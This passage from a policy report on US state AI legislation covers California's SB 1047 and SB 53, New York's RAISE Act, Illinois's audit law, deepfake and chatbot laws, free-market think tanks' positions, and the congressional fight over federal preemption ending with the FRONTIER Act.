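Connecticut's SB 2, another broad bill, passed the state Senate in 2024 and 2025 but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed it. Connecticut has since enacted the CART Act, whose first requirements took effect on 1 October 2026. Employers who give legal notice of mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI was involved (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

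### Frontier AI laws

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Opponents objected most to the liability, since a developer cannot control what others do with a model, especially one whose weights anyone can download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because he thought a model's size was a poor measure of its danger, not on free-market grounds. He agreed with the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

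Wiener returned with SB 53, a bill based on disclosure, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise alarms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of this codifies what the big companies already claim to do.

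The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final law is close to SB 53. It adds an office that receives the companies' reports and can create further disclosure rules, but no new whistleblower protection, probably because New York law already had some (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). An audit requirement was also dropped during negotiations that had "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

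Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same definitions and thresholds as the other two laws but makes large developers submit their frameworks to an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the law also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating AI. Many free-market groups would welcome that provision.

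The free-market side is divided on these laws. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, reviews all three in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He finds that they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The R Street Institute includes the RAISE Act and Colorado's 2024 act in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of the worst state AI policies. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026), another AEI author, Howell, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that frontier developers cannot do it alone. That argument supports adding to the regulation of developers while keeping it in place.

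Opponents have focused on audits. CCIA argued that an audit mandate in New York would add inflexible costs without making anyone safer, and noted that the European Union's code of practice lets some developers assess themselves. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that nobody yet has the means to audit frontier models credibly. This is a serious practical problem, and Ziosi and colleagues agree that California needs to build its evaluation capacity. But an auditor in Illinois mainly has to check whether a company followed its own published framework, which is easier than certifying that a model is safe.

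Some safety advocates criticize the laws as too weak. SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about a risk, and it could drop a commitment by updating the document (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025)). Auditing a company against a weak framework would not fix this, but publication at least lets legislators, journalists and rival companies see how weak the framework is.

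Opposition to the frontier laws came mainly from industry and national groups, and SPN's state affiliates were much less visible than in Colorado. Industry was also split. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed. The full duties, including the audit, apply only to companies above the revenue threshold, so the usual charge that big firms welcome rules their rivals cannot afford is weak here.

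### Deepfakes, chatbots and children

The free-market objection to deepfake laws is about speech more than cost, and courts have partly accepted it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. In July 2026 xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. Violations carry penalties of up to $500,000 each. Techdirt is critical of Musk, but its *Judge To xAI* (2026) agreed that the law was not narrowly tailored. The judge refused an injunction in September, mostly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, and the free-speech question remains open.

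Chatbot bills raise a similar worry about breadth. A Washington Examiner op-ed, *The high price of regulating AI*, argues that Nevada's and Illinois's limits on AI therapy could deter harmless screening tools and shield licensed therapists from competition, hurting people who cannot afford a therapist. But many conservatives put protecting children ahead of light regulation. ALEC itself wants laws on child sexual abuse material to cover deepfakes. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), written for the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, treats state AI laws as evidence of what Americans want. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* criticizes some states for combining child-safety rules with frontier mandates to get around Trump's executive order on state AI laws. Republicans who support the child-safety rules then have to accept or reject the whole package.

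### Two charges of coordination

Each side accuses the other of running a national campaign disguised as local lawmaking. Free-market writers point to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan forum of legislators led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney and convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit. The sponsors of the Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut and original Texas bills took part, and critics call the results "copycat" bills. They make a similar complaint about safety groups that promote frontier bills in Republican states. Republican state representative Sarah Lightner introduced a frontier bill in Michigan in 2025. Critics of the free-market side reply that think tanks provide independent-sounding support for what technology companies already want.

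The evidence of shared text is strongest for the frontier laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement in the three states, and OpenAI promotes the pattern as "reverse federalism", a national standard built up from state laws. A commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center calls the three laws "an intentionally coordinated set". If so, the complaint about a patchwork is weaker, because a company that complies with one law already meets most of the requirements of the other two. Sharing draft bills is also ALEC's purpose, so free-market groups have little basis for objecting to the method.

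On the free-market side, the Colorado letter is the clearest evidence of an alliance with industry, since think tanks and trade groups both signed it to ask for a delay. It does not show that anyone paid for the signatures, and the think tanks had their own reasons to sign because they had opposed regulation of many other industries. Testimony suggests a larger role for companies. The Colorado General Assembly's record of one hearing on an AI bill lists NetChoice and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a national free-market group, against the bill and CCIA in favour of amending it.

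Youngkin's veto message repeats free-market arguments, but it is limited evidence that a think tank changed the outcome. Industry lobbyists were making the same arguments, and a Republican governor may well have believed them already. Showing that influence would require more specific evidence, such as a draft that a sponsor copied or a legislator who says a study changed their vote. Evidence of this kind links the Frontier Institute to Montana's right-to-compute act. In Colorado, the evidence points instead to the Chamber of Commerce and the governor's policy group.

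Funding and staff moves raise similar questions about the safety side. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, and another has joined Anthropic. A fourth now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* discloses all of these moves. They show a small group of people moving between the funders, companies and agencies involved in frontier AI policy, much as the same few people appear repeatedly in the right-to-compute campaign.

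## Should Congress override state AI laws? The dispute among conservatives

State Policy Network wants the federal government to leave most decisions to states and communities. It argues that local policies suit local conditions better, and that the country learns more from many different policies than from "a single, top-down approach". Yet many groups in the network want Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, a step known as preemption.

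SPN appears to have taken no public position on AI preemption. Taking one would be awkward because its members disagree. Its board in 2025 included an officer of the Heritage Foundation, which has opposed broad preemption. SPN could support preemption without contradicting its objection to federal overreach, since the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, but it does not seem to have made that argument.

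### Which members want preemption

On 28 January 2026, 43 organisations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited time. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* credits Americans for Prosperity with leading the effort. The signatures on Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) include three technology trade groups (NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association) and 11 state groups. Ten of the 11 are affiliates in State Policy Network's *Organization Directory*:

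- Bluegrass Institute (Kentucky)
- Freedom Foundation of Minnesota
- Goldwater Institute (Arizona)
- James Madison Institute (Florida)
- John Locke Foundation (North Carolina)
- Mackinac Center (Michigan)
- Mountain States Policy Center (Idaho)
- Pelican Institute (Louisiana)
- Rhode Island Center for Freedom and Prosperity
- Rio Grande Foundation (New Mexico)

SPN did not sign, but some of its national partners did, including Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute, the American Consumer Institute and Young Voices.

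More than 50 affiliates did not sign either, including Montana's Frontier Institute. Five months earlier, Utah's Libertas Institute and Ohio's Buckeye Institute had signed the letter against Colorado's AI law, but neither signed this time. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since the organisers may not have asked everyone.

Support looked weaker in March, when a second coalition wrote to Congress in favour of the White House's legislative framework. Only five of the ten affiliates signed that letter, which Independent Women (2026) published. Goldwater, James Madison, Mackinac, John Locke and Mountain States did not sign, nor did R Street or the Competitive Enterprise Institute. They may simply have disliked the letter's long praise of President Trump, or had too little time to decide.

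Two affiliates had split over an earlier, much broader proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy endorsed it despite generally favouring "state-level decision-making", according to Christian Post's *Nonpartisan group calls for moratorium on AI regulation in Virginia*. The Texas Public Policy Foundation objected that the moratorium would also override the AI bills then nearing passage in Texas.

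The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *state AI policy preemption* (2025) recommended a narrower moratorium that would block "the heavy-handed approach of states like California" but spare states that were trying to follow the Trump administration's AI policy. This is more an objection to losing Texas's law than a defence of state authority. Congress would struggle to write that distinction into a statute, and would probably have to list the kinds of legal duty it wanted to bar.

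### The case for one national rule

Developers usually offer the same AI model in every state, so a law in one state can affect people who never voted for its legislators. The January signers warn that a few states could set "de facto national standards". The Cato Institute, another SPN partner, adds that a developer might keep a product off the market everywhere to avoid breaking one state's law. Cato argues that state laws meant to help developers can also burden them, since a firm would have to apply 50 times if every state ran its own regulatory sandbox and none recognised the others' approvals.

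This reasoning is much stronger for laws on how companies build models than for laws on how people use them. A developer cannot easily train separate models for California and Texas, but an employer in Denver can give rejected applicants an explanation without changing anything for applicants in Dallas.

The signers also argue that differing state rules raise prices and impose compliance costs on start-ups. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that California's rules could become the national standard, since companies would then have only one set of rules to follow. The signers could still fairly object that Californians chose those rules for everyone, but that objection is about democratic accountability rather than a patchwork of state laws.

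Supporters of preemption present it as a pause, during which existing law would still apply and Congress could write a lasting framework. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* goes further and argues that AI regulation "must come from the federal government". But a pause may make a lasting framework less likely. Companies facing strict state laws have a motive to accept a federal compromise, and they lose much of that motive once Congress suspends those laws.

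### The conservative case for state authority

Heritage objected to the ten-year moratorium mainly because it would have removed state safeguards without replacing them. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (2025), Heritage researcher Daniel Cochrane also pointed out that the text covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, and that its definition could include TikTok's video feed or Instagram's recommendations. At least 12 states required age checks or parental consent before minors could use such platforms, and companies could have argued that the moratorium blocked those laws.

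The Institute for Family Studies, also an SPN partner, warned that the moratorium would override state bans on pornographic deepfakes, including those of children. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reproduces the warning. Advocates of preemption have since accepted, in the March 2026 letter, that states should enforce laws protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud, so the child-safety objection has less force than it had in 2025.

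Conservatives also defend the states as laboratories. Cochrane argues that competition between states reveals the best and worst ways to regulate a fast-changing technology. Tech Oversight (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, quotes Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, as saying "Let the states experiment." The argument is strongest when a law mainly affects the state that passes it, but rules on model development often affect other states too.

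Cochrane partly concedes this. He calls the California and Colorado approaches harmful to small developers and would let Congress set "narrow, targeted limits" on bills modelled on them. Heritage and the January signers therefore object to many of the same laws. They disagree about how much else Congress should block, and about whether it must first pass protections of its own.

Heritage's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane 2025) proposes an alternative in which companies could opt into an "AI charter" issued by a state or the federal government, much as they now choose where to incorporate. A company that met the charter's conditions on matters such as transparency and child safety would get some protection from lawsuits. If xAI took a Texas charter for its Grok model, California could not impose stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered.

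The plan keeps states involved, but it would still override California's law, with a Texas rule instead of a federal one. States would also have a reason to offer lenient charters to attract companies. Hodges and Cochrane would add federal minimum protections to prevent this, which brings back the problem of getting Congress to agree.

Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, accepts that preemption is a normal part of American law. He prefers the approach of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, whose federal AI bill would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Such a federal minimum would address the fear of losing state safeguards, but companies would still face rules that vary by state.

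Republican state legislators had their own laws to protect, and several joined a press conference that Americans for Responsible Innovation organised against the moratorium (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*). In Texas, 16 state senators from both parties, led by the Republican Angela Paxton, asked their US senators to oppose any moratorium. They were concerned about foreign cyberattacks and rapid progress toward artificial general intelligence, as well as about children. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* takes the opposite view.

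Safety groups helped spread these conservative objections. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax about past warnings from conservative politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor (Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025)). Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies had their own reasons for opposing the moratorium, so the advertising does not make the objections insincere.

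### How large is the patchwork?

Most state AI bills fail, and many of those that pass impose no requirements on companies, yet advocates of preemption often cite the number of bills in state legislatures. ALEC's figures appear in Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*, and Hayden uses figures from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), from the Consumer Federation of America, which favours regulation, takes its figures from two other trackers, the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

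| Tracker | Bills in 2025 | Became law | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC | more than 1,000 | 118 | AI-related bills |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | AI-related bills |
| Vanderbilt | 1,065 | 219 | all AI legislation, as of 11 August |
| IAPP | 56 | 6 | general rules for private organisations, as of July |

The trackers' counts differ mostly because they define an AI bill differently. A broad count includes study committees, rules for government agencies and budgets that fund a university programme. IAPP excludes these, along with laws on a single industry or use, so it also misses some laws that bind companies. The date of the count matters less. Vanderbilt had already counted 219 new laws by August, well above MultiState's figure from late in the year, which suggests that Vanderbilt uses a broader definition.

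By MultiState's count, only 26 of the 136 laws regulated AI companies directly. Hayden reviewed 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33, in just 12 states, with duties specific to developers or to organisations using AI. That figure depends on a fairly strict definition, because Hayden also lists 69 consumer-protection laws in 28 states. Still, it is far smaller than the 1,200 bills that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited in 2026 as proof that states were going in 50 directions.

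Winters and Weiland add that 62% of the laws signed in 2025 came from states Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only 12th by number of laws signed. These figures contradict the claim that Democratic states pass most AI laws. They don't address the claim that a few large states set national rules, since one California law on frontier models can matter more to a developer than a dozen laws creating study committees.

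None of these totals measures whether the laws conflict. A company can meet identical duties in two states at little extra cost, but incompatible duties could force it to build separate products. The patchwork claim therefore exaggerates the law as it stands, but is more reasonable as a forecast. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) finds that legislatures turn more to substantive rules each session. But *The State of State AI* (Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, found that lawmakers had moved from sweeping frameworks towards narrower transparency rules, which are easier to reconcile.

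State AI laws are also an uncertain guide to public opinion. Hayden reads them as a sign of what Americans want, but concedes that laws also reflect the interests with the most lobbying power. State lawmakers who fought the moratorium cited broad public opposition to it, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. But that moratorium would have lasted ten years and included no federal rules, so people who opposed it might still support a shorter one that included them.

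### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The moratorium reached the Senate in June 2025 as part of Trump's main budget bill. Senators changed it into a condition on broadband funding, so a state that kept regulating AI could lose federal money. On 1 July they voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the measure had clearly lost. Hodges and Cochrane attribute the defeat largely to conservatives focused on the family, who had been alienated by how broad the measure was.

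In its AI Action Plan, published later that month, the White House still suggested withholding federal funds from states that regulate AI too heavily, but it did not define "too heavily".

In November Republicans in Congress tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Trump publicly asked for the provision (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that its sponsors had still not released the text days after the attempt began. Attorneys general of both parties from 36 states urged Congress to refuse (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025), and the attempt failed.

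Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December, seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" (WLF (2026)). A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the order directed federal agencies to challenge them and put states' broadband money at risk. It exempted child-safety measures. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the state laws it considered "onerous" but missed the deadline.

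The threat still worked on some legislatures, mostly Republican ones. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes how Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, promoted a bill on frontier models and companion chatbots at a hearing on 24 March 2026. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models. In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding. Frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed under federal pressure, and Virginia lawmakers also held back.

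The White House had less influence over Democratic states such as New York and Illinois, which enacted frontier AI laws. By discouraging Republican legislatures from writing their own, it probably made it easier for the states it most distrusted to set the pattern for such laws. It also used federal money to steer state lawmakers, which is close to the pressure that SPN's Center for Practical Federalism teaches officials to resist.

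In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal standard that would override state AI rules, in the framework that the second coalition letter endorsed. On 4 June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

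The draft addresses much of Heritage's criticism of the 2025 moratorium. It would preempt state laws for a shorter period, it adds federal duties, and it seems to leave alone most laws on deepfakes or on how businesses use AI. It would probably suspend much of the frontier legislation in California, New York and Illinois. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it (StateScoop, *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*).

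On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its cosponsors. The bill gives developers duties that increase with their size, including risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The sponsors present these as uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Free-market groups that want a national rule may therefore have to accept audits, which some of them have opposed in the states.

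Supporters of preemption have little prospect of passing a law without such concessions. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that preemption requires support from both parties because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.
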